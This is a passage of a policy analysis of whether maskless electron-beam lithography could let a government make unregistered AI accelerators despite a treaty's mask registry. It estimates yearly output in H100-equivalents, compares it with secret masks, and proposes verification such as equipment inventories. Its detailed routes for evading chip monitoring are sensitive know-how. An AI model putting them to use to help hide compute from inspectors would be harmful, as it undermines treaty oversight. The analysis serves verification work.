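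A registry could cover templates, though they would be easier to hide than masks. A template is the same size as the pattern it prints, so one for a full scanner field carries 8.6 cm² of pattern, compared with 137 cm² on an ordinary mask. Platzgummer and colleagues expected that their mask writer could also make templates. With a beam current of 1 µA and a dose of 100 µC/cm², exposing the whole 8.6 cm² would take 14 minutes, or under two and a half hours at ten times the dose. Manufacturers can also press copies from a master template without writing the pattern again. A government with a mask writer and an imprint machine might therefore produce unregistered chips much faster than it could with a wafer writer, if it could control the defects. Inspectors would need to log templates and their copies at every imprint machine, as well as masks at every scanner.

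X-ray lithography has normally used masks too. According to SPIE's *Proximity X-ray Lithography*, no known material makes an image-forming lens or mirror for X-rays, so the mask sits within a few micrometres of the wafer and casts a shadow on it. The Canadian Light Source uses masks with gold shapes on a sheet of graphite. In *X-ray Nanolithography*, Daley, Lim and colleagues describe making features under 40 nm wide at MIT with modest equipment, using a mask and a simple source that fires electrons at a copper target.

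The uncertain case is Substrate, an American start-up that announced an X-ray machine powered by a particle accelerator in October 2025. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, list its claims, including features of 12 nm and an overlay of 1.6 nm or better. They add that the company makes almost nothing public about how the machine works. (Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say the analysts had no access to confidential information.)

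Substrate's published description never mentions a mask. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* suggested that this may hint at direct writing, but labelled the idea speculation. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* raised the same possibility. Two other accounts suggest that the machine uses a mask, though neither shows where the detail came from. Sacra, which profiles private companies for investors, describes engineers mounting reticles in the machine, and Wccftech's *American Chip Startup ‘Substrate’ Vows to End the U.S. Dependence on ASML* mentions a "mask/resist flow".

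Substrate's economic claims are better evidence of whether it uses masks. The company says it can print every layer of an advanced chip at high throughput and sell wafers for about $10,000 each. A machine that drew each pattern with a focused beam is unlikely to manage that, so Substrate probably uses masks, but only the company can confirm it. It plans to keep the machines in its own American factories, so inspectors would at least have few places to visit.

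All these masters are physical objects that someone has to make and load, so a registry could include them if the treaty defined a mask by what it does. A definition based on scanners, or on plates of a standard size, would miss most of them. Comparing a master with a chip layout would also require different software for each method. For a helium mask, an inspector would have to calculate how the atoms interfere before knowing what pattern the holes print.

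### Printing the lines and writing the cuts

The hybrid route starts from the way chipmakers already produce very fine wiring. They restrict a layer to straight parallel lines, which a scanner prints more reliably than shapes that turn corners. They then double the number of lines by coating the sides of each one with a thin film and removing the original, which leaves two narrower lines where the film stood. *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)*, a 2012 Multibeam paper by Liu, Tran and colleagues, gives the example of 40 nm lines that become 20 nm lines.

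The result is a uniform grating, which the factory turns into a circuit by cutting the lines wherever one wire should end and another begin. The cuts are too close together for an immersion scanner to print in one exposure, so at this size they need four masks. In 2010, Yan Borodovsky of Intel suggested making the cuts with another machine, using either one EUV mask or an electron beam. Lam proposed a multi-column electron-beam version the same year and called it complementary electron-beam lithography.

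Every design could use the same grating mask for a layer like this. Only the cuts differ between designs, and if a beam writes them, no mask contains the cut pattern.

Liu and colleagues planned a machine with 88 columns above a 300 mm wafer, each carrying about 25 nanoamperes, for a total of 2.2 µA. (The paper misprints the total as 2.2 milliamperes.) They expected it to handle about five wafers per hour. Its total current is more than twice that of a multibeam mask writer, but most of the speed comes from the small area to be written. In a sample of logic wiring, cuts covered only about 3 per cent of the area, and the design allowed for up to 5 per cent.

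A sparse pattern needs less charge, so it takes less time to write. Liu and colleagues calculate that, at a dose of 30 µC/cm², exposing 5 per cent of the wafer takes 7.8 minutes and exposing 40 per cent takes 62.6 minutes. Loading and alignment add about two minutes. This saves time only if the beam can jump from one cut to the next.

Jumping between cuts also takes time, because the beam has to settle before each shot. Liu and colleagues assumed 10 nanoseconds to expose a cut and 20 for switching and settling. In their sample, 28 of the 37 cuts lay along two lines, so the beam could move along each line without stopping to settle before each cut. This reduced the average time per cut to about 16 nanoseconds. The cuts are also all nearly the same shape, so each column can use one fixed beam shape and, unlike a variable-shaped beam, put its full current into every shot.

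Five wafers per hour is a calculation for fairly coarse cuts. Smaller cuts need a higher dose to keep shot noise down. With the dose adjusted for this and cuts covering 3 per cent of the wafer, Liu and colleagues get the following rates:

| Width of cut | Dose, µC/cm² | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 100 | 2.5 |
| 20 nm | 80 | 3.1 |
| 28 nm | 60 | 3.9 |
| 32 nm | 40 | 4.9 |
| 45 nm | 20 | 7.7 |

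These figures come from a company's description of a machine it wanted to build, and they rely on simulated beam widths. Multibeam's latest machine has about 18 columns. At 25 nanoamperes each and the same 30 µC/cm² dose, they would expose 5 per cent of a wafer in roughly 40 minutes, or about 1.5 wafers per hour including overhead. Multibeam currently claims one or two wafers per hour per chamber. The match may be a coincidence, but it supports the suspicion that the claimed rate assumes a sparse pattern.

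Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed for the finest layers. A cut must sever one line without touching the next. With lines and gaps of 20 nm, a cut 40 nm across can miss by at most 10 nm, and variation in the cut's width and in the lines reduces that margin. Multibeam's overlay specification allows errors of up to 15 nm on 50 nm lines. Patel and colleagues give a rule of thumb that overlay should be about a tenth of the feature size, which here means 2 nm. They also report that TSMC's tightest wiring, which repeats every 23 nm, already uses separate cut masks. The leading factories have therefore adopted the method of cutting a grating of lines, but they use masks for both the grating and the cuts.

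### One set of masks, many chips

Chip companies have sold a more extreme version of this idea for decades. A structured chip starts as a standard array of transistors, memory and other circuits that many customers share. Woo, a product-marketing director, explains that only the top layers are customised, so each design needs a handful of new masks instead of a full set.

A small example shows how. Suppose the array consists of identical tiles, and each tile is a selector with four data inputs and one output. Two signals, A and B, choose which input reaches the output. Above each input are two places where the factory can put a via. A via in one place connects the input to the supply voltage, a logical 1, and a via in the other connects it to ground, a 0. The choice of vias decides what the tile computes:

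| Tile becomes | Input for A=0, B=0 | Input for A=0, B=1 | Input for A=1, B=0 | Input for A=1, B=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four inputs with two options each give 16 possible functions. An XOR tile and an AND tile that share A and B can add two one-digit binary numbers, with the XOR giving the sum and the AND giving the carry. Other vias in the same layer can connect the tiles. Multipliers consist largely of adders, and AI accelerators consist largely of multipliers and memory. If the factory writes the via layer with a beam, an adder and a different circuit would leave identical entries in the mask log.

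eASIC sold chips close to this, with programmable logic and custom wiring that depended on a single via layer. An electron beam could write that layer for the first samples, before the customer paid for any mask. Intel later bought eASIC, and I-Connect007 reports plans to make structured chips on Intel's 10 nm process. In 2006, Fujitsu and Advantest founded a joint venture, e-Shuttle, which used electron beams to make small batches of 65 nm chips so that customers could test a design without buying all its masks. Neither company replaced masks in mass production, but both showed that factories can combine printed and written layers on the same chip.

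Structured chips also let a factory pause production partway through. Tekmos' *Mixed Signal ASICs* says the company can often start wafers before a customer's design is complete, because only the later steps make the circuit specific, and that this saves about five weeks. A factory could therefore hold a stock of legal, unfinished wafers, which an unregistered site might complete with only the equipment for the last few layers. If those layers were coarse top wiring, a laser writer might be enough to pattern them.

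Regularity can also help inspectors. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, uses a via-configured chip for sensitive hardware, and its *ViArray* (2021) claims that the chip's regular structure makes trusted parts easier to verify. An inspector who already knows the array needs to examine only the custom layers of a finished sample.

### How far this could go for an AI accelerator

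At least one AI chip already works this way. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a language model's parameters into the chip. Its HC1 chip, made on TSMC's 6 nm process, measures 815 mm² and holds an 8-billion-parameter model. Switching models requires changing two metal layers and takes about two months, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Taalas planned its second model for the same silicon platform. AMD has since bought the company for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

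Taalas uses masks for the two custom layers, but a wafer writer might be able to draw them. If the 8 billion parameters were spread evenly over the whole chip, each would have a square about 320 nm wide. Drawing a few connections in that space is much easier than drawing the chip's transistors, and could be within the resolution Multibeam claims, which is 50 nm for dense lines. This estimate is rough because part of the chip does other work and Taalas keeps its method of storing parameters secret.

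Even so, a mask registry would lose little of its ability to count chips. The shared layers of an HC1 are clearly those of an AI chip, and inspectors could count the wafers that received them, but they would no longer know which model each chip runs. That would matter more under a treaty that banned particular models than under one that limited total computing power. The chip runs one fixed model (apart from small adjustments), so it can't train new ones. A state that wanted to develop AI systems in secret would still need general-purpose accelerators.

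The more serious evasion would be a base that passed for something harmless until the last layers turned it into an accelerator. Generic transistor layers would make such a chip larger and slower. The selector tile in the example needs about 16 transistors, while an AND gate designed for the purpose needs six. Signals also have to travel further across a larger circuit, which slows it down and uses more power. For illustration, if a generic base took twice the area for the same circuit and ran at 70 per cent of the speed, each wafer would provide 35 per cent as much computing power, so nearly three times as many wafers would be needed.

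A manufacturer can avoid much of the penalty by building ready-made multipliers and memory into the base. This suits an accelerator better than most chips, because an accelerator repeats the same few blocks thousands of times. EE Journal (2008) describes a partial version, with a fixed processor, memory and controllers, and a 400,000-gate region left open for later customisation. But the more multipliers a base contains, the more it looks like an AI chip to anyone who studies the registered masks. The base would also need fixed circuits for fast connections to memory and to other chips, since generic tiles handle these connections poorly, and those circuits would be another clue. Taalas's design avoids high-speed external memory, so the memory circuits could be missing. A cheating government would have to give up some performance to make the base look less like an AI chip.

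The factory could avoid that choice by going back to gratings and cuts. Transistor gates can also start as parallel lines, so the factory could print generic gratings for the gates and the fine wiring, then write all the cuts, contacts and vias for a purpose-built accelerator. The chip would lose little density, because its final layout could be nearly the same as one made entirely with masks. But every layer moved from the scanner to the wafer writer takes machine time. With ten written layers, a machine that wrote one layer on five wafers per hour would complete one wafer every two hours. The finest layers would also need better overlay than any wafer writer on sale has demonstrated.

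## How many AI chips a maskless line could make

The time it takes to write a layer sets a ceiling on output. A factory that patterns wafers by direct writing can finish at most

W = 8,760 × a × r × n / L

wafers in a year. Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, a is availability (the fraction of those hours that a machine spends working), r is the number of wafers on which it can write one layer in an hour, n is the number of machines, and L is the number of written layers on each wafer. The number of working chips is then

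C = W × d × y

where d is the number of dies (chips before cutting) on a wafer and y is the yield, the fraction of dies that work.

The formula assumes that writing is the slowest step. That seems safe at one wafer per hour, because the equipment that etches, coats and cleans would have only about 20 layers to handle each day. The factory would still need all that equipment, and its first finished wafer would take weeks.

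### Three cases at 28 nm

The main case takes the speed that Mapper claimed for its FLX-1200, one wafer per hour for patterns down to the 28 nm node. Everything else is an assumption:

- Availability is 80 per cent, which is generous for a machine that never entered regular production.
- The machine writes 40 layers, the low end of the range for a 28 nm mask set.
- A wafer holds 60 dies. This suits a chip of about 815 mm², the size of Taalas's HC1 and close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure.
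- Half the dies work.

The last assumption has the least support. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (Wieland, Pradelles and colleagues, 2019) describes endurance runs that covered uptime as well as pattern quality, but the only results its abstract gives are line widths. Mapper's published tests measured patterns rather than working chips.

With these numbers, one machine writes 7,008 layers a year. That is enough for 175 wafers and about 5,300 working dies.

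A hybrid design produces many more chips from the same machine time. If a scanner prints 36 of the layers from registered masks and the wafer writer adds only the last four, 7,008 written layers are enough for 1,752 wafers and about 53,000 working dies.

A single-beam machine could make almost no chips. A 10-nanoampere spot beam needs about 980 hours to write one dense layer, so it would take more than five years to write all 40 layers on one wafer.

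| Machine | Hours per layer | Written layers | Wafers per year | Working dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multibeam, whole chip | 1 | 40 | 175 | 5,300 |
| Multibeam, hybrid | 1 | 4 | 1,752 | 53,000 |
| Shaped beam, whole chip | 98 | 40 | 1.8 | 54 |
| Spot beam, whole chip | 980 | 40 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Spot beam, hybrid | 980 | 4 | 1.8 | 54 |

The single-beam rows assume that every written layer is half covered. If the four written layers in a hybrid each had only 5 per cent coverage, a spot beam could finish about 18 wafers a year, or about 530 working dies. That estimate leaves out the time to move the wafer and settle the beam. Many laboratory machines also can't take a 300 mm wafer.

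Yield could change the results more than speed. If writing causes all the losses, each of 40 written layers has to come out right on 98.3 per cent of dies for half the dies to work. At 95 per cent per layer, the final yield is 13 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 1.5 per cent. The hybrid has only four written layers, so its yield at 95 per cent per layer is still 81 per cent. It would then produce about 63 times as many working dies as the fully written design, instead of ten times as many.

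### What the dies are worth in H100s

A 28 nm die does far less computing than an Nvidia H100. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI accelerator made at 28 nm, gives a way to estimate how many such dies would match one H100. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chip entered Google's data centres in 2015 and can perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

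In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as a Total Processing Performance of 15,824. This measure multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand. The TPU scores 92 × 8 = 736, so one TPU is worth

736 / 15,824 = 0.047 H100-equivalents

and it takes about 21.5 TPUs to match one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database of who owns the world's AI chips, compares chips by their peak 8-bit operations, which gives the same ratio.

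If each working die performs like one TPU, a machine writing whole chips produces about 240 H100-equivalents a year. The hybrid produces about 2,400, or roughly 850 if its generic base delivers only 35 per cent as much computing per wafer, as in the earlier illustration. The spot beam, writing whole chips, produces a quarter of an H100-equivalent a year.

The 815 mm² dies in this calculation are larger than a TPU, which Jouppi and colleagues put at no more than half the size of a 662 mm² Intel processor. Each die has room for about two and a half TPUs, so counting in TPU-sized dies raises the annual totals to about 600 for whole chips and 6,000 for the hybrid.

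The lower totals are probably the better guide, because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. With half a defect per square centimetre, scattered at random, only about 2 per cent of 815 mm² dies would be defect-free, compared with about 19 per cent of TPU-sized dies. Roughly 177 TPU-sized dies fit on a wafer, so one machine's 175 wafers would yield about 5,900 working TPUs, or 275 H100-equivalents.

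Even 240 H100s overstates the machine's yearly output, mainly because of memory. The TPU reads its external memory at 34 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for an H100. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the year's 5,300 dies are equivalent to only about 53 H100s.

Jouppi and colleagues tested six applications that represented 95 per cent of the work Google ran on its TPU, and memory limited the speed of four of them. To run at full speed, the TPU has to use each byte it reads from memory about 1,350 times. One application used each byte 200 times, which capped it at 15 per cent of the chip's peak speed, and another used each byte only 64 times, which capped it at 5 per cent. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the faster memory of a contemporary graphics card would triple the TPU's actual speed, so better memory could recover some of the lost speed without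 a finer node.

The treaty's main target is training, and Google designed this TPU to run models after training. Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which the TPU can't multiply. It can multiply 16-bit integers, but only at a quarter of its usual speed. Comparing it with the H100 at 16 bits halves the estimated annual output to about 120 H100-equivalents. A designer could add floating-point circuits, but Jouppi and colleagues note that a 16-bit floating-point multiplier can take six times the area of an 8-bit integer one.

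A modern designer might improve on Google's 2015 TPU. The team had only 15 months to design, build and deploy it, and arithmetic circuits cover 30 per cent of the die. But adding multipliers would require even more data from memory.

Chips made on the older process also use more power for the same computation. Google's server with four TPUs was rated at 861 watts and drew 384 in tests, so 5,300 chips would need between 0.5 and 1.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how a treaty could find and control AI chips, allow about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent in a modern data centre. At that rate, 240 H100-equivalents would draw about 0.24 megawatts.

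### Why a finer node would not help yet

A 7 nm chip would use less power and do more computing, but no published result supports writing a whole AI chip at 7 nm or below. The tightest wiring at 7 nm repeats about every 40 nm, so the lines are about 20 nm wide. By the rule of thumb given earlier, each layer should line up to within 2 nm. Nobody has shown that overlay with any of the wafer writers described earlier. The best reported results for Mapper's machine were 42 nm lines and an overlay of 15 nm.

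Suppose someone solved the accuracy problem while keeping the FLX-1200's speed for 42 nm lines. If shot noise sets the dose, halving the line width cuts throughput eightfold, so a layer with 20 nm lines would take about nine hours. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, of which about a dozen are the most critical, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that argues for tighter export controls. At nine hours for each of 12 critical layers and one hour for each of 68 others, a wafer would take 176 hours, which works out to about 40 wafers a year.

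At 30 working dies per wafer, that is about 1,200 chips. If each matched Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm accelerator with roughly a third of the H100's speed, together they would equal about 380 H100s, between the two estimates for whole chips at 28 nm. A finer node would therefore save electricity and space, but it wouldn't greatly increase the total computing power of the chips one machine could make in a year, because slower writing and extra layers would offset most of the gain.

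### Small enough to matter

A machine writing whole 28 nm chips would need twelve wafers, or about 24 days of full production, to exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues' draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. The draft also sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Google gave each TPU 8 gibibytes, so five wafers would supply the 150 chips needed to exceed the memory limit.

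Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how much computation such a cluster can do. Running at half its peak 8-bit speed, it takes 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the amount above which training would need approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, above which the treaty would ban training. On the same assumptions, 240 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven weeks. A cluster of TPUs would take much longer in practice, because its chips have slow memory and lack floating-point arithmetic.

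The draft treaty also has a gap at older nodes. It defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or finer and treats AI chips as a subset of them. Multibeam mainly targets 45 nm and above, so an accelerator made on its machines might fall outside the definition. Scher and colleagues intend the cluster limit to cover any chips that can train or run AI, but a real treaty would have to make that explicit.

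Two other proposals, both listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, set much higher limits, based on processing speed. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would require licences at 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The table shows how long one machine would need to reach each limit if every die performed like a TPU and none wore out. It assumes that the limits refer to 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs 989 trillion per second.

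| Limit | H100-equivalents | Whole chips | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 24 days | 2.4 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, licensing | 101 | 5 months | 15 days |
| Aguirre, licensing | 1,010 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10,100 | 41 years | 4 years |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 101,000 | 410 years | 41 years |

One wafer writer is therefore a serious problem for a treaty with a very low limit, but it barely matters for one that prohibits only the largest clusters. Several machines would shorten these times in proportion, but the only known ones are the two to four multibeam or multi-column machines identified earlier.

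The output is tiny compared with the world's existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure probably counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total, and Epoch AI has separately put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

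On that basis, one machine writing whole chips would add about 0.001 per cent to the stock each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's current TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The machine would need about 8,000 years to match that.

A government could also cheat more easily by using existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after investigators trace what they can, on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Buying chips might also be cheaper than making them. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 240 would cost about $7.5 million, less than the $10 million assumed earlier for a single multi-column wafer writer. Making chips with a maskless line therefore makes sense only for a government that can't hide or smuggle enough existing ones.

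### Secret factories and hidden computers

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because such a factory would be too large and complex. They expect this to remain true in the coming years. They don't support the claim with a calculation, but it is consistent with the evidence on direct writing, since nobody has shown a wafer writer that could pattern a frontier chip.

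The claim doesn't extend to 28 nm chips. A secret line that finishes 175 wafers a year handles one wafer every two days, which is closer to the scale of a research cleanroom than of a commercial factory, and this small scale makes it easier to hide. It still wouldn't be easy to build, because it would need people who could make 28 nm transistors work and equipment for hundreds of steps besides lithography.

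Koopmanschap and Barten caution that as AI methods improve, developers need less computing power for the same result, so a treaty has to set lower limits. Smaller and simpler factories could then produce enough chips for a violation, and secret factories would become feasible. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, 240 H100-equivalents could do what takes more than 58,000 now. Their treaty might slow this trend by restricting the research behind it, but they don't assume the restriction would work perfectly.

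Even with lower limits, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory to be easier to find than the data centre it supplies, so they think the search for hidden computers would fail before controls on factories did. Satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their large cooling plants. In one test Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

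A year's output from one machine falls in the range that the strictest treaty would have to monitor but that is hard to detect by satellite. The TPUs' inefficiency would make the building somewhat easier to spot, since 240 H100-equivalents could draw as much power as a modern cluster of 1,000. The hybrid's 53,000 chips would draw about 5 to 11 megawatts, which might be detectable by satellite.

Koopmanschap and Barten want to search for hidden data centres only once, when the treaty begins. They assume that inspectors will track every new chip after that, so no hidden stock can grow. A hidden wafer writer would allow such a stock to grow, though slowly. If its chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest tracking chip-making equipment, which would make more sense for wafer writers than for most machines because so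 few exist.

### Memory and packaging

Besides a processor die, a modern AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, and advanced packaging to connect the memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these as separate bottlenecks. They say that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron currently make HBM, and that TSMC dominates the packaging, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring HBM production, testing, packaging and assembly as well as the factories that make processors.

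A government could write the memory too, but that would take most of its machine time. Scher and colleagues define one H100 as having 80 gigabytes of memory. If each memory die holds 2 gigabytes and measures one square centimetre, one accelerator needs 40 dies and a wafer holds about 600. A wafer of 60 processors would then need four wafers of memory. If processors and memory have the same number of written layers and the same yield, only 35 of the machine's 175 wafers a year would hold processors. Memory factories also use a different process, so the government would have to master two.

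Doing without HBM would be more practical. Google's first TPU used ordinary memory chips and sat on a card that plugged into existing servers, so it needed no advanced packaging. Ordinary memory would also be much harder for inspectors to track than HBM, because it goes into all kinds of computers. The drawback is low bandwidth. The year's output would match 240 H100s in arithmetic but only 53 in memory bandwidth.

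Memory and packaging therefore make it very hard to secretly copy an H100, but they don't stop a government from making a slower chip. Fedasiuk and Torres also count memory and packaging among China's three bottlenecks, but they consider the third, processors, the hardest to replicate. Their judgement is about making millions of chips. A direct-writing line would make thousands, so a few diverted shipments of HBM might be enough to supply it.

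### A secret mask would be faster

A government could also make an unregistered mask set and use it on a scanner it already has. Since each mask has to be written only once, the two methods take the same machine time for a single layer when

N = M / (t_w − t_s)

where N is the number of wafers, M is the time to write the mask, t_w is the time to write the layer directly on one wafer, and t_s is the time to print it with a scanner. With ten hours per mask, one hour per directly written wafer and 275 scanned wafers per hour, N is just over 10. Direct writing therefore loses from the eleventh wafer onwards.

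The set of 40 masks would take 400 hours, or under 17 days, on one mask writer. Inspecting and repairing the masks takes more time, and if that doubled the total, the break-even would rise to 20 wafers. A newer mask writer that needs 3 to 5 hours per mask would lower the break-even to between 3 and 5 wafers.

Even at finer nodes, direct writing saves time only for the first few wafers. An immersion scanner may need two to four masks for one critical layer at 7 nm, which raises the mask-writing time to between 20 and 40 hours. If a direct-write tool takes nine hours to draw that layer on each wafer, it uses up that time in about two to four wafers.

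The break-even point on cost, calculated earlier, is higher, at 57 wafers for a $10 million machine that writes one wafer per hour. Both break-even points are well below the 175 wafers that the machine could finish in a year. Direct writing would be faster and cheaper only for a very small run, such as the dozen wafers that would just exceed Scher and colleagues' limit. For a larger run, a government would choose direct writing to avoid having a mask that inspectors might find, or because it couldn't use a scanner unobserved.

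Scanners are also far more productive once the masks exist. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the immersion scanners China buys can expose 275 to 330 wafers per hour. At 275 wafers per hour, a scanner could expose as many layers in 26 hours as the wafer writer does in a year. Assuming the same 80 per cent availability, 40 layers and 60 dies per wafer, and 50 per cent yield, one scanner could supply about 48,000 wafers a year, or 1.4 million working dies. If each die matched the TPU's performance, together they would equal about 67,000 H100s. This is an upper limit because the rest of the factory would also have to handle that many wafers.

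China alone has several hundred DUV scanners, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. They estimate from ASML's sales figures that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024, and calculate that these could support several million wafers a year of 7 nm-class chips, which looks optimistic. Their ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year for one machine assumes that it runs every hour of the year at 275 wafers per hour. If each wafer needed 80 immersion exposures, 90 machines could finish at most 2.7 million wafers a year, and printing the critical layers two to four times would reduce the total further.

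Even a small part of that capacity would far exceed what wafer writers could do. Fedasiuk and Torres expect the existing Chinese fleet to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. They report that yields could be as low as 20 per cent on the 5 nm process that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is developing. At that yield and 60 dies per wafer, Huawei's target would take about 133,000 wafers. Directly writing 1.6 million much weaker 28 nm dies would take about 300 machines at one wafer per hour, even at a yield of 50 per cent.

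Keeping a scanner running in secret would be harder than making masks for it. Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often done on site by ASML. A wafer writer might depend less on its maker's engineers, since Wieland and colleagues describe the FLX-1200's electron optics as modular and replaceable in the field. But the owner would need a supply of replacement modules, and Mapper no longer exists to make them.

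## What direct writing takes from a mask registry, and what inspectors could check instead

Direct writing can put a pattern on a wafer without a mask, so inspectors can no longer infer from registered masks that the designs being made are registered too. How much this matters depends on how much of the chip the wafer writer writes and whether inspectors know about the writer.

### A declared factory with a declared writer

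Suppose a factory tells inspectors that it has a wafer writer alongside its scanners. If a chip has 36 printed layers and four written ones, the log lists 36 masks, and inspectors who know the process can tell that four patterns are missing. If the writer makes every layer, the log has no entry for the chip. Either way, inspectors know which machine made the missing patterns but not what the patterns look like.

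Inspectors still have other evidence, though. A directly written wafer goes through the same coating, etching and cleaning as one printed with a mask, and the factory has to track it through hundreds of steps to avoid skipping any. The finished chips go to a tester, which feeds in signals chosen for that design and checks the results. An AI accelerator and the read-out chip for an infrared sensor need different test programs, so the test records help show what the factory made. Packaging records show how many chips passed and where they went. Inspectors can also ask for the pattern files and watch the machine run. A factory open to this kind of inspection is the easiest case for a treaty to handle.

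### A declared factory with a hidden writer

If a factory conceals its writer, inspectors who rely on the mask log alone will conclude that it is complying.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* includes site searches and gate monitoring partly for this reason, though it never mentions wafer writers. At the gates, inspectors would look for machine parts coming in and undeclared chips going out. They would also check the building for secret rooms and watch the factory's purchases for undeclared machines and materials.

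The wafers would also provide evidence. Unless the hidden room contains a complete production line, they have to go back to the main factory after each written layer for etching and other steps. If a wafer keeps returning with new patterns that no scanner exposure explains, it must have been patterned on another machine.

### Registered masks, finished by writing

If a direct-write tool finishes generic base wafers printed from registered masks, inspectors would have an accurate count of the wafers but might be wrong about which chips they became.

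The count of base wafers is still valuable because it limits how many chips anyone can finish. A treaty could treat every base wafer as holding the most powerful chips its masks allow until the owner shows what it became. This would burden companies that sell structured chips for ordinary purposes, and someone would have to work out what each base could become. But a government would gain little by leaving the last layers blank.

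Inspectors can also count unfinished wafers. If the wafers leave the factory, its shipping records should match the arrivals at the finishing site. That site needs equipment for the last few layers and a tester programmed for the final design, so inspectors could identify an accelerator from the test records even where the mask log doesn't show it.

### An undeclared line

A mask registry has no information about an undeclared factory, even one that doesn't use direct writing, because such a factory could use hidden masks. But a factory that uses direct writing doesn't need a scanner or a supply of masks, two of the things inspectors would be tracking. They would have to look for its other equipment and materials, its staff, its electricity use and the computers that eventually use its chips.

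To find undeclared factories, Baker proposes satellite searches, monitoring of equipment and material sales, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The nuclear record suggests that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the detection work. Baker counts four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on intelligence tips, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Its routine procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four, but almost all of these examples come from countries that hadn't accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection rules.

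Baker also found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards. If governments behaved the same way with chips, one that cheated would be more likely to put a wafer writer in an undeclared building than beside an inspected production line.

Some leakage may be tolerable. In a post defending its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects inspectors to account for effectively all newly made chips. The post's author still guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, mainly because they were hidden before the treaty began. One direct-write machine might add 240 H100-equivalents in a year, at most 2.4 per cent of that total. But the author expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, and the machine could keep replacing some of them.

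### An inventory of writers

The simplest remedy is a list of every wafer writer and mask writer, with its owner, location, number of beams, maximum beam current and largest wafer. The list has to include mask writers because one secret mask set can produce far more chips than a wafer writer. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a similar register of chip-making equipment in *Part III* of their series on AI chips with built-in rule enforcement. Inspectors would make random visits to check that each machine was at its registered factory and working on its registered production line.

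An inventory shows inspectors where the known machines are and lets them estimate the most those machines could make. It fails if someone leaves a machine off it. The starting list of multibeam wafer writers would be short, because only two to four are known to exist and very few companies make them.

Governments already have some of the information, because exporters need licences for many of these machines. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online copy of its export rules, gave the following thresholds on 12 August 2026 under entry 3B001, which covers equipment for making semiconductors.

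| Equipment | Controlled if |
|---|---|
| Machines for direct writing on wafers (3B001.f.4) | They use a deflected, focused electron beam and have either a minimum beam size of 15 nm or less, or an overlay error below 27 nm |
| Machines for making masks (3B001.f.3) | They use a deflected, focused electron, ion or laser beam and have either a spot smaller than 65 nm with an image placement error below 17 nm, or a second-layer overlay error below 23 nm on the mask |
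| Imprint machines (3B001.f.2) | They can produce features of 45 nm or less |
| Scanners with light of 193 nm or longer (3B001.f.1.b) | They resolve 45 nm or less and have an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less |

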